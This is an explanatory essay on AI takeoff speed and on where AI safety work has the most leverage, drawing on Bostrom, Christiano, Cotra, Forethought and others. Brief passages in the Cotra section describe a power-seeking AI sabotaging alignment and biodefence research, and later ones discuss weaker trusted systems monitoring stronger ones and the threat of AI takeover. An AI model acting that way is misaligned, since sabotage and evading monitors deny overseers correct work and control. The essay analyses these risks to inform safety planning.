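# Does AI Safety Work Matter Most If Takeoff Lasts Months to a Few Years?

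## What takeoff speed and leverage mean

*Takeoff* is the period from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. Authors usually call the starting point artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and the end point superintelligence. Nobody knows how long takeoff would last, and authors have considered lengths from minutes to centuries.

AI safety work is the research, policy and institution-building that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The people who do it have to choose what to work on before they know how takeoff will go. According to one line of argument, their work matters most if takeoff is *intermediate*, lasting a few months to a few years. A shorter takeoff would leave no time to use what they had prepared, and a longer one would give the rest of society time to improvise a response. Judging that argument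 requires clear terms, but different authors use the same words for different things.

### Takeoff length and timelines

Takeoff length is how long takeoff lasts, so a fast takeoff is a short one. *Timelines* refers to how long it will be until takeoff begins. The two are easy to confuse because "short timelines" and "fast takeoff" both sound like things happening quickly, but takeoff could begin soon and be slow, or begin much later and be fast.

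A person can expect AGI soon and a slow takeoff after it, for example AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2060. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who are not particularly worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will then take a very long time to transform the physical world.

The opposite combination is a late, fast takeoff. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, describes how this could happen. Programmers might lack one key insight for a long time while they work out everything else. Once someone has it, the system could go from below human level to far above it with almost no pause. Reaching human level can therefore be hard even if going beyond it is easy.

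A belief about when takeoff will start is probably still evidence about how fast it will be, and vice versa, though people disagree about which way the evidence points. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that later takeoffs will be slower, partly because if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, it will take longer both to reach AGI and to advance beyond it. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite, that a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts soon.

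### Bostrom's three classes

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity. Between these points there may be what he calls the crossover, after which the system's own work drives its further improvement more than anybody else's does. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A takeoff of three weeks fits none of these classes, so he presumably means the boundaries loosely.

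*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, points out that the class of takeoff affects which responses are feasible. This is the useful part of the scheme for safety work.

A slow takeoff leaves time for political responses. People can try one approach after another, train and credential new experts, organise campaigns, negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them. They can also build new kinds of secure infrastructure if these turn out to be needed. Bostrom adds that most preparations made before a slow takeoff would become obsolete, because better solutions would gradually emerge during it.

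A fast takeoff leaves almost no time to deliberate, and it could be too late to change the outcome before anyone notices anything unusual. In slower versions of a fast takeoff, people might still manage an action that was elementary or planned in advance, which Bostrom compares to flicking open the "nuclear suitcase". He writes that humanity's fate in a fast takeoff "essentially depends on preparations previously put in place".

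A moderate takeoff gives people some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation, test different approaches or solve complicated coordination problems. Bostrom says there is not enough time to develop or deploy a new political system, surveillance regime or computer network security protocol, but people could apply existing systems to the new problem. Developments might also stay secret among a small group of insiders, whereas news of a slow takeoff would have plenty of time to spread. He expects turbulence as individuals and groups compete for position, which might prevent an orderly response or allow more radical solutions than would be possible in calmer times.

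All of this is coarse, informed judgement about events with no precedent. "Moderate" includes takeoffs of two months and of eight years, though a government could do far more in eight years. The argument about intermediate takeoffs concerns a narrower range.

### One takeoff, several labels

Later authors kept Bostrom's terms but changed the durations. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure nearly the same transition as Bostrom, from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds our capacities in almost all areas. They use only two classes, fast (days, weeks or months) and slow (years or decades), so they would count a six-month takeoff as fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Their advice to focus safety research on fast takeoffs therefore covers some moderate ones in Bostrom's sense.

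Other authors prefer the terms "hard" and "soft", but they also define them inconsistently. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) says a hard takeoff takes minutes, hours or days and a soft one takes perhaps many months or years. *AI takeoff*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, classifies a takeoff lasting months as hard.

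*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) made a bigger change by proposing to measure takeoff by the economy instead of the machine. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists Christiano's definition alongside Bostrom's. Christiano calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the four years didn't have to finish first, the test would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles lies within a four-year interval in which it at least doubles (as long as the economy isn't otherwise shrinking).

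A slow takeoff in this sense is still fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, while an economy growing at 3 per cent needs some 23 years to double. A takeoff can also count as fast by Christiano's test even if people living through it would probably say that things had been speeding up for a while. Suppose world output grows by 3, 3, 10 and 30 per cent in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output rises by only about half over the first four years, so it does not double over four years before it doubles in one. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues more generally that AI may improve gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until it is about to reach the transformative level.

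Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the two ways of measuring also diverge when companies make rapid gains inside their laboratories before deploying anything. To deal with this, Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities improve) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on some domain grow). He measures capabilities takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them, which is roughly the point where Bostrom starts measuring.

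The table applies four of these schemes to one hypothetical case, a passage of eighteen months from AGI to superintelligence.

| Author | What the author measures | Labels | Eighteen months would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Time from near-human AI to AI far beyond us in almost all areas | Fast: days to months. Slow: years or decades | Fast, if one counts it in months, though close to the border |
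| Sarma | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Hard: minutes to days. Soft: many months or years | Soft |
| Christiano | Growth of world output | Slow: a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling. Fast: it does not | Slow or fast, depending on how output had grown beforehand |

Two people could therefore agree about every event in the story, month by month, and still take opposite sides in a debate about "slow takeoff". The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, thinks this has wasted a great deal of time. Many people now use "slow" to mean smooth, without sudden jumps, but Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a sharp one, since AI would be contributing to AI development throughout. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

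The disagreement is partly about facts, not only terms. Christiano expects that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, a slightly worse one will already have transformed the world. Whether he is right affects what a takeoff would feel like and who would be ready for it. But before treating any two authors as opponents, it helps to convert their labels into months and check what event each starts counting from.

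### Leverage and probability

*Leverage* is how much good an extra unit of work does if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely the scenario is. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term this way to compare timelines, and it works equally well for comparing takeoff lengths.

If V(w) is the value of a scenario's outcome when people have put in w units of work, the leverage of one extra unit is V(w + 1) − V(w). Economists call this marginal value, and it's easy to confuse with how dangerous the scenario is. A very dangerous scenario has almost no leverage if nothing anyone does now would change the result. A scenario also has little leverage if it will go well anyway, or if so many people will be working on it that one more makes little difference.

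Choosing a scenario to work on requires multiplying its leverage by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year of well-aimed work would do 5 units of good in a fast takeoff, 3 in an intermediate one and 1 in a slow one, and that their probabilities are 10, 40 and 50 per cent. The expected gains are then 0.5, 1.2 and 0.5, so the intermediate takeoff is the best target even though leverage is highest in the fast one. If 20 percentage points of probability moved from intermediate to fast, the fast takeoff would become the best target, with an expected gain of 1.5 against 0.6 for the intermediate one. If a project would help in several scenarios, its expected gains add up. A project that does 2 units of good in every scenario has an expected gain of 2, which is higher than that of any specialised option in this example.

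So, strictly speaking, the claim that safety work matters most in an intermediate takeoff is about leverage. It could be true even if intermediate takeoffs were too improbable to be worth planning around.

Forethought separates two ways to do good: lowering the risk that AI takes control from humanity, and improving the future that follows if it doesn't. The value of the first depends on how good that future would be. Forethought roughly estimates that this future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by the end of 2027. At the top of that range, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have higher leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than 1.5 points. If they thought the 2035 scenario twice as likely as the 2027 one, the threshold would be three points.

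This calculation treats the probabilities as fixed. Some work, such as an agreement to slow AI development, would help by changing them, so the simple product is the wrong formula for that work.

### Built-in safeguards and readiness

"Preparation" covers two things that a shorter takeoff affects very differently. One is a *built-in safeguard*, which works without anyone having to act during takeoff. The clearest case is an AI whose designers got its goals right before it began to improve. Sarma argues that if systems are designed correctly, with the right values and stable goals, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one. It is very uncertain whether designers can meet that condition, but the argument shows why a built-in safeguard doesn't need a long takeoff to be worth having.

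*Readiness* consists of plans, tools, people, agreements and authority put in place before takeoff for use during it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments draw up contingency plans and tie reassessment to observable events, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes starting early on designing institutions for new areas of governance, including the rights of digital beings. It also recommends building an understanding of the coming challenges, so that people can get up to speed faster when decisions arrive. These preparations have no effect until somebody uses them, and using them takes time.

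The time available depends on the speed of takeoff. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis model, includes the option of enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up with an improving AI. This might work for much of a soft takeoff. Enhanced humans could, for example, control the AI's access to the equipment it would need to produce more hardware. Enhancement would fail in a hard takeoff, which by definition moves too quickly even for enhanced humans.

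Bostrom's remark that everything depends on earlier preparations in a fast takeoff and the argument for intermediate takeoffs, which holds that a fast one would leave no time to use those preparations, can both be right. In a takeoff of a few hours, the preparations that matter are built-in safeguards and perhaps a switch that someone is authorised to throw at once. Many real measures would combine built-in safeguards with human decisions. For example, a monitoring system might raise the alarm automatically but leave the decision to shut down to a committee, so the shutdown would have to wait until the committee decided.

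## The case that preparation counts most in an intermediate takeoff

The argument for concentrating on intermediate takeoffs can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most preparations need some time during takeoff to take effect.
2. Given enough time, other people will do the same work unprompted.
3. In between, people have time to use preparations but not to replace missing ones, and the outcome is still open.
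4. So an extra unit of earlier work changes the outcome most in an intermediate takeoff.

Two quantities determine how wide the intermediate range is. *Activation time* is how long a preparation takes to have its effect once takeoff has begun. *Mobilisation time* is how long others take, once takeoff has begun, to add as much relevant work as existed at its start. A vaccine stockpile might have an activation time of weeks, because people only have to hand out the doses, while building the factories from nothing could take years. The argument works best for preparations like this, which are quick to use but slow to make.

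The argument is weakest for built-in safeguards, which take almost no time to activate, so it is mainly about readiness. It requires early work to be less useful in fast and slow takeoffs than in intermediate ones, but not useless.

### Where the premises come from

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. Forethought has carefully compared leverage across timelines, but not across takeoff lengths. Several authors have defended individual premises, often while arguing for a different conclusion.

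Bostrom supports the first premise when he says that people in a fast takeoff could take only elementary or pre-planned actions. Ajeya Cotra supports it too, since the plan she describes for using AI to make AI safe fails if takeoff lasts days or weeks. Forethought makes the related point that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI or reforms to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. This point fits the third premise better than the first because it concerns how long preparations take to make rather than to use.

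The second premise has the most support. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to spread concern about AI so widely that society might do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They think support would likely match or exceed that for work on climate change. Researchers would also have a much better idea of what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, adds that in a slow takeoff, many of the problems of getting AI to do what people intend will already have appeared in ordinary, less dangerous systems. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious, so people who were already worried would do most of the research.

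The third premise has less support. Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff gives people some chance to respond. Christiano discusses a takeoff that he calls slow but expects to last only a few years. He says policymakers will have time to understand and react, but "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". These are judgements about how hard the problem is and how competent people will be under pressure, and nobody has a good way to check them.

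The conclusion needs all three premises. Without the first, the best target would be the fastest takeoff, because other people would add the least there, which is roughly how Cotton-Barratt and Ord reason. Without the second, a longer takeoff would give preparations more time to work, so leverage would keep rising or level off. Without the third, preparations could be usable and scarce in a one-year takeoff and still make no difference, either because the problem was too hard for any realistic amount of preparation or because people would have managed without it.

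Even if all three are true, they only put the peak somewhere between very short and very long takeoffs. Whether it comes at six months or ten years depends on the activation and mobilisation times, which nobody has measured.

### From rats to Einstein

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates how little time a moderate takeoff might leave. It uses an invented scale, loosely modelled on IQ, on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the "village idiot" 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. In one case, AI matches rats in 2020 and gains two points a year, reaching chimps in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, the average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. (At that rate, rats to chimps should take ten years, not fifteen, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) For the fifty years after 2070, some people would still be smarter than the machines. People could work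 with AI systems as equals, test and retest them, and build institutions. Alexander sees little point in planning for this case now, because people in 2070 will have far more resources for it.

He then argues that the scale is wrong. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, but only about five million to get from chimps to humans. Random variation alone accounts for the gap between an average person and Einstein, with no further evolution. So he moves rats to 30, chimps to 60, the village idiot to 90, average humans to 98 and Einstein to 100. At the same two points a year, AI reaches the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055. By 2060 it is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot.

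The two stories have the same dates up to 2050. Someone who saw AI overtake the village idiot that year could not tell from the record whether AI would reach average human ability in four years or twenty, or Einstein's in five years or seventy. Waiting for a clear sign before preparing would be a serious mistake in the faster story, though fine in the slower one.

Alexander also gives a more abrupt version, based on the history of computer Go with fifty years added to each date. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. On the same timeline, AI would still be less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066.

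Alexander does not make the whole argument, however. He groups moderate takeoffs with fast ones because both would leave too little time to deal with the problem as it arose, so people should plan ahead. He never asks whether anyone could use the plans in a takeoff lasting days. He was also less sure of the illustration a year later. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he says he had found the underlying argument really convincing when he first heard it and had thought the data supported it.

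Another of Alexander's examples is awkward for the second premise, because it suggests that people may have a long time to prepare and not use it. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so Alexander imagines 100 Martian colonists whose numbers double every twenty years on a planet that can support ten billion. They decide not to worry until they are 75 per cent of the way to the limit. By then they have had roughly 523 years to prepare and have about eight left. (These figures follow from the doubling rate; Alexander gives 458 and six.)

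### Cotra's crunch time

Cotra gives the fullest account of what people might do during an intermediate takeoff, in an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2026. She gave the interview in October 2025, when she was a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and has since joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

"Crunch time" is her name for the period that begins when AI has automated all or nearly all AI research at the leading company, or perhaps at several, and ends when there is superintelligence that nobody can control. It is similar to takeoff but may start earlier, because an AI could be excellent at AI research while people were still better at many other things.

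Her default length for crunch time is about twelve months, but she also mentions six and eighteen, and at one point a window of one, two or six years. Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarises her view as "perhaps a year or less". In that time AI might make the progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years. She thought that by the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. She may now expect this sooner, since she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software engineering forecasts she made in January 2026 already feel much too conservative. But that is much stronger evidence about when crunch time will start than about how long it will last.

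The plan is to use AI systems for protective work when they would otherwise be improving the next AI systems. Cotra says that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this. She thinks that, by default, almost all AI labour would go into making AI better and more plentiful. A complete pause would cut that share to zero, and companies could choose any share in between. She would also like them to slow down, and she sees protective work as much of the purpose of a slowdown.

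The first job would be alignment, which means getting AI systems to be honest and to do what people want. Each generation of AI would help people align the next. Systems that can find weaknesses in power grids and weapons could help patch them before attackers find them. AI could help detect new pathogens and develop medical countermeasures faster, and with enough robots it could also help manufacture protective equipment. More speculatively, Cotra hopes AI could help people find the truth together and reach compromises, including on how countries should divide resources in space and how the United States and China can avoid a war.

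Wiblin objects that people should use AI on these problems as soon as it can help, and asks why Cotra singles out crunch time. Cotra partly agrees, and says nobody should wait until then to begin. But she gives two reasons for thinking that AI's help is most valuable just before events move too fast for people to keep up. First, little time may remain by then, so people should concentrate on work that produces results quickly. Second, AI that is good at AI research can help to fill in its own gaps. If it is poor at moral philosophy or biodefence, people can direct it to develop systems that are better at them. The most useful help might therefore not exist until very late.

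Some preparations take too long to leave until takeoff is under way. The clearest case is physical infrastructure, including stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment. Cotra thinks it also takes years for an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to become familiar enough that anyone would consider it in a crisis. Even spending money takes preparation. A grant at Open Philanthropy typically starts with a fairly junior employee and goes through two, three or four layers of approval, and she doubts that this process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. Computing power might also have become much more expensive by then. A foundation could protect itself by holding shares in chip companies, or by owning chips that it rents out in normal times.

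Cotra describes several ways the plan could fail, and thinks the most likely is that companies won't carry it out. They have published no figures for how much of their AI labour they would redirect, and a company that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead. If a company had the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people, she says, perhaps only 100 of them would be working on safety. That might still be more than the company had before, but it would not be much when everything else was moving so fast.

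An AI that wanted to take power would have a reason to do alignment research badly, and Cotra points out that it would have the same reason to sabotage biodefence or anything else that made people harder to overpower. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques, which get useful work out of AI that people don't fully trust, will be good enough for early systems. Abilities could also arrive in an unlucky order. AI might become brilliant at AI research and little else, and then discover a method that led very quickly to general superintelligence. People would know for months that crunch time had started but have no useful AI labour to redirect. The leading company might also keep its best systems from outsiders such as foundations, though Cotra bets that the leading companies will still be close together and selling access when crunch time begins.

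She does not claim that leverage peaks in a takeoff of this length. Her point that help is worth most just before things go crazy compares moments within a single takeoff, whereas the argument about intermediate takeoffs compares takeoffs of different lengths. She supports only the part of that argument about fast takeoffs. The plan requires a window of at least six months or a year that people can see coming, and it would not work in days or weeks. If clear warning signs appeared, she would want to stretch the transition to ten or twenty years. But this is a preference about which takeoff would go best, and an extra year of earlier work may well matter less in a safer takeoff. She also thinks people should use AI for protection whether the transition takes one year or ten, which does not particularly support the idea that preparation loses its value as takeoff gets longer.

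### One preparation in three takeoffs

Suppose the leading AI companies agree, before takeoff, to move half their computing power to safety work when a certain event occurs. The event might be AI both writing and reviewing most changes to a company's own code, which Cotra would like companies to report. Wiblin suggests the figure of half in the interview, and Cotra replies that such a contract would probably run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would also be difficult, because somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research, and regulators would need far more technical expertise than they have. Serious preparation would therefore include permission from the competition authorities, a list of projects that count as safety research, and trained auditors.

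Suppose also that the event happens on the first day of takeoff, confirming it takes two weeks, and switching the computers to new work takes another two, so the activation time is a month. Without a prior agreement, the companies and governments first spend eight months negotiating one. These durations are invented.

| Length of takeoff | Time with half the computing power on safety, with a prior agreement | The same, without one |
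|---|---|---|
| One week | None | None |
| One year | 11 months | 3 months |
| Fifteen years | 14 years 11 months | 14 years 3 months |

In the one-week takeoff, superintelligence arrives while the auditors are still confirming that the event has happened. The companies could install an automatic switch that moved the computing power within hours, which would make the agreement more like a built-in safeguard, but the research would still have to produce something in a few days. AI researchers might do a great deal in that time, but Cotra notes that deep theoretical problems can require several insights that each build on the last. A hundred AI systems working in parallel can search for the next insight together, but they still have to find the insights in order. People would also need time to check the results before trusting them.

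In the one-year takeoff, the agreement nearly quadruples the time spent on safety work. The extra eight months also come at the start, when what researchers learn can still affect how companies build the later, more dangerous systems. The table probably understates the difference, because it assumes that companies that start without an agreement would manage to negotiate one while racing each other.

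In the fifteen-year takeoff, the agreement adds less than 5 per cent, and it might not stay useful that long. Within a few years, companies might no longer develop AI by changing code in the way the trigger describes, and the firms that signed might no longer be the leaders. Governments would also have had time to write something better.

However, the agreement adds the same eight months of safety work in the one-year and fifteen-year takeoffs. If every month were equally valuable, the agreement would do equal good in both. It does more good in the one-year takeoff only if extra months are worth less when there are already 171 of them. That seems likely, since researchers would presumably do the most useful work first, but it is an additional assumption. The example also assumes that people in the fifteen-year takeoff eventually negotiate. If, like the Martian colonists, they never do, the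 prior agreement adds nearly fifteen years of safety work in the fifteen-year takeoff and at most eleven months in the one-year takeoff.

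## The views that leverage is greatest in fast or in slow takeoffs

Leverage could be greatest in slow or fast takeoffs rather than intermediate ones. If other people are as slow to act as the Martian colonists, leverage may keep rising as takeoff gets longer. If the preparations that matter need no time to take effect, leverage may be greatest in the fastest takeoffs, because almost nobody else gets a chance to contribute.

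### The case for fast takeoffs

In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) argue that an extra unit of safety work matters more in a fast takeoff, because the total amount of safety work would be perhaps hundreds of times larger in a slow one. So they advise safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs, even though they would much prefer a slow one.

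They give no formula, but a simple one shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people have done 1,000 researcher-years of work when takeoff begins, and each doubling of the total improves the chance of a good outcome by the same amount. If a fast takeoff adds no further work, ten extra researcher-years beforehand raise the final total by 1 per cent. If a slow takeoff adds 200,000 researcher-years, the same ten raise it by only about 0.005 per cent. Early work then has about 200 times as much leverage in the fast takeoff, so a researcher should aim at the slow one only if it is more than about 200 times as likely.

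Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that doing work in sequence has some benefits, but they expect the quantity of later work to outweigh them. Those benefits could be a reason to favor early work, since later work can build on it, whereas many latecomers would all be working at once. But a slower takeoff leaves latecomers more time to build on each other's results.

Researchers who join during a slow takeoff would also be better informed, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord think could make their work several times more valuable. That would lower the leverage of work done today, because today's work would be a smaller share of the total. If each later researcher-year is worth five of today's, the slow takeoff adds the equivalent of a million researcher-years, and leverage is about 1,000 times higher in the fast takeoff instead of 200 times.

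Shlegeris reaches a similar conclusion by asking who does the safety work. He thinks it is mainly people already worried about catastrophe if takeoff is fast, but companies too if it is slow. Some of his examples are techniques he had once credited to the foresight of safety researchers, such as using today's AI to help check the next system's answers, or having AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so a person can judge between them. By 2022 he thought companies would obviously try the simple versions anyway.

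Companies now plan to use AI to make later AI safe, as Cotra pointed out in her interview with 80,000 Hours. But this supports Shlegeris less than it seems to. Forethought notes that many people in the AI safety community work at or with the leading AI companies, so it is hard to tell what the companies would have done on their own.

A commenter on his post also disputed his starting point, arguing that, by most reasonable definitions of alignment, people with no particular concern about catastrophe already did most of the research. If that is right, even a fast takeoff starts with a fairly large amount of such research, and the contrast with a slow one shrinks.

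In a slow takeoff, Shlegeris wants worried researchers to work out which parts of the problem companies will neglect, and to work on those. This requires guessing what will be obvious to whom, and when. The figure of 200 to 1 misses these differences because it counts all safety work together. Suppose companies spend 200,000 researcher-years on making their products reliable and only 50 on a failure that will appear in much more capable systems. Ten more researcher-years spent on that failure would add 20 per cent to the work on it. A researcher with good judgement about what others will miss could therefore have a lot of leverage in a slow takeoff, though a typical researcher would have very little.

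### Work that nobody has time to use

Safety work aimed at fast takeoffs can be scarce and still be useless. If takeoff lasts four days, a manual for auditing a superhuman AI does almost no good, even if few others exist. Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare the extra work with the total but don't consider whether anyone could apply it in time.

How much this matters depends on what counts as fast. Their fast takeoffs include ones that last months, and people could use a good deal of earlier work in nine months. Someone who followed their advice by preparing for a nine-month takeoff would be doing what the argument for intermediate takeoffs recommends. The two views conflict only over takeoffs of days or weeks.

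Defenders of the fast view can answer that built-in safeguards need no time. Addison (2021) writes in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* that if a single system takes off quickly, researchers should try to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, since there will be only one attempt, and should get the leading laboratories worried enough to use whatever solution exists by then. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also limit their advice to direct technical work, the kind likely to produce built-in safeguards.

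This answer works only if the safeguard is inside the system that takes off. Researchers have to design it for an AI they have not seen, and may guess wrong about what that AI will be like. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect an AI modelled on the brain to be much harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, so a method that relies on reading that structure might fail completely on a brain-like AI. In a slow takeoff, people could discover the mismatch and try something else.

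The developers also have to be willing to use the safeguard. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who replied to Addison, explains this with the "alignment tax", the extra time, money and computing power needed to build a safe version of a system. In a fast takeoff some developers will accept the tax and others won't, so a lower tax makes it more likely that a careful developer finishes first. In a slow takeoff with many developers, all of them have to keep accepting it. Byrnes thinks they might accept 1 per cent more training time. He is much less hopeful if safety requires a hundred times the computing power and three extra years of tests.

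Research that lowers the tax would therefore help in either case, so the existence of built-in safeguards doesn't by itself show that leverage is highest in fast takeoffs. That conclusion also depends on the claim that in a slow takeoff somebody else would have lowered the tax in time.

### Whether the first units of work do the most good

Even if a safeguard needs no time, finding it might take far more work than anyone will have done before a fast takeoff. In February 2017 a reader commented on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, asking whether its conclusion depended on how hard the problem was and linking to an illustrative curve. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as work accumulates, early and late work raise it only a little, while work in the middle raises it a lot. A fast takeoff might not leave enough time to get past the flat part at the start.

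The reply in the thread accepted only a modest adjustment for this. None of the arguments about the problem's difficulty seemed very robust, so it made sense to spread one's guesses over a wide range of difficulties. The curve was also plausible mainly if its horizontal axis was logarithmic, meaning that each step multiplies the amount of work instead of adding a fixed amount. On such an axis, the units of work that do the most good lie further left than the picture suggests.

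The example in the table assumes that W units of work give a W² / (W² + 100²) chance of success. The chance is 50% at 100 units, and its curve is a symmetrical S when W is on a logarithmic axis.

| Total work done | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1 per cent | About 0.2 percentage points |
| 100 units | 50 per cent | About 0.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 units | 99 per cent | About 0.002 percentage points |

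With only 10 units of work, the situation is nearly hopeless, and one more unit does less than half as much good as it would in the middle, but still about a hundred times as much as it would with 1,000 units. Hard problems therefore reduce the leverage of work aimed at fast takeoffs, but they don't necessarily bring it below the leverage in slow takeoffs if slow takeoffs attract an enormous amount of extra work.

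A curve that is S-shaped on an ordinary axis can give the opposite result. If the chance of success barely rises until people have done 900 units of work, and success becomes likely at 1,100, an extra unit is almost worthless in a fast takeoff that stops at 10 and very valuable in a slow one that reaches 1,000. According to the reply, someone could reasonably believe in a curve like this, but only with a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding. This seems a fair standard, because a person would have to know roughly what a solution looks like to say that 10 units are useless and 1,000 are nearly enough.

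### The case for slow takeoffs

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* claims that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. A natural reason, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord give, is that researchers can by then see the systems they have to make safe. It is plausible that work is most productive then, but this doesn't yet show that a person working today has more leverage if takeoff is slow. It does show this for work that produces things that last until takeoff and stay useful during it, such as trained researchers, working organisations and money. A researcher who finishes training just before takeoff can do four days of well-informed work in a four-day takeoff and ten years of it in a ten-year one.

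Money is the clearest case, because funders may be able to spend it on AI labour. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, more than 80 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grant money was going on salaries, and she thought most of it might go on AI labour within a few years. Forethought points out that AI labour would be much easier to scale up, because once an AI can do a job, a funder can hire as many equally skilled copies as it can afford without having to find and train anybody. In a slower takeoff, there is more likely to be a long period when AI workers are good enough to help and people can still control them.

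In Forethought's podcast conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, its researchers William MacAskill and Tom Davidson take this further by discussing the case for spending most philanthropic money during the period of very rapid AI-driven progress rather than before it. By then, investments might have grown to 10 or 100 times their present value, and AI labour would have removed the difficulty of hiring. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from a much more sceptical starting point. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that people will know more about the problem later, so they need a compelling reason to spend resources on it now.

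Donors who save their money to spend during takeoff need it to last long enough to spend the money well. MacAskill worries that learning to give away huge sums might require a series of real-world attempts, which more AI thinking can't speed up. If each attempt takes six months to show results, a donor can learn from perhaps one attempt in a one-year takeoff and nearly twenty in a ten-year takeoff. By this argument, savings keep becoming more valuable as takeoff lengthens well beyond a few years.

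However, a longer takeoff might not give outsiders access to the best AI for longer. Cotra explains that if companies' growth rates rise as they grow, say from 2 per cent to 4 and then 8, the company that reaches each stage first pulls further ahead. If growth rates were constant, the ratio between leader and follower would stay the same. So the leading companies might be close together and selling their best systems when takeoff begins, but one might later be far enough ahead to stop selling them. Cotra is very uncertain how this would develop. A donor who had access for only the first year of a ten-year takeoff would be in much the same position as a donor in a one-year takeoff.

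Some early research should also be more useful in a longer takeoff. Forethought thinks the most viable ways to prevent AI from taking control rely on weaker, trusted systems to constrain stronger ones, for example by monitoring them and helping to train them. These methods work less well if AI improves so fast that the trusted systems soon fall far behind. Work on them now would do the most good in a takeoff slow enough for each generation to constrain the next, unless someone else would have developed them by then anyway.

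Getting people to adopt a solution also takes time. Byrnes says that after someone has found good safety practices, it could take years or even decades for everyone who matters to agree that following them is sensible and in their own interest. Standards committees are slow, and governments and treaties are slower. He would be content to wait if takeoff lasted a hundred years. Ten years might be enough if someone immediately found a cheap solution that was easy to understand and also worked on more powerful systems, but he thinks people would more likely need to have started before takeoff began. Early work would therefore matter in takeoffs of ten years or more, which are several times as long as those in the argument for intermediate takeoffs.

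### Whether others will do the work

All of these benefits are available to everyone else too. Institutions get more warning in a slow takeoff and can buy AI labour themselves. Forethought expects people who are already concerned to have fewer great opportunities left, because governments, philanthropists and others will put in more resources and there will probably be less risk left to remove.

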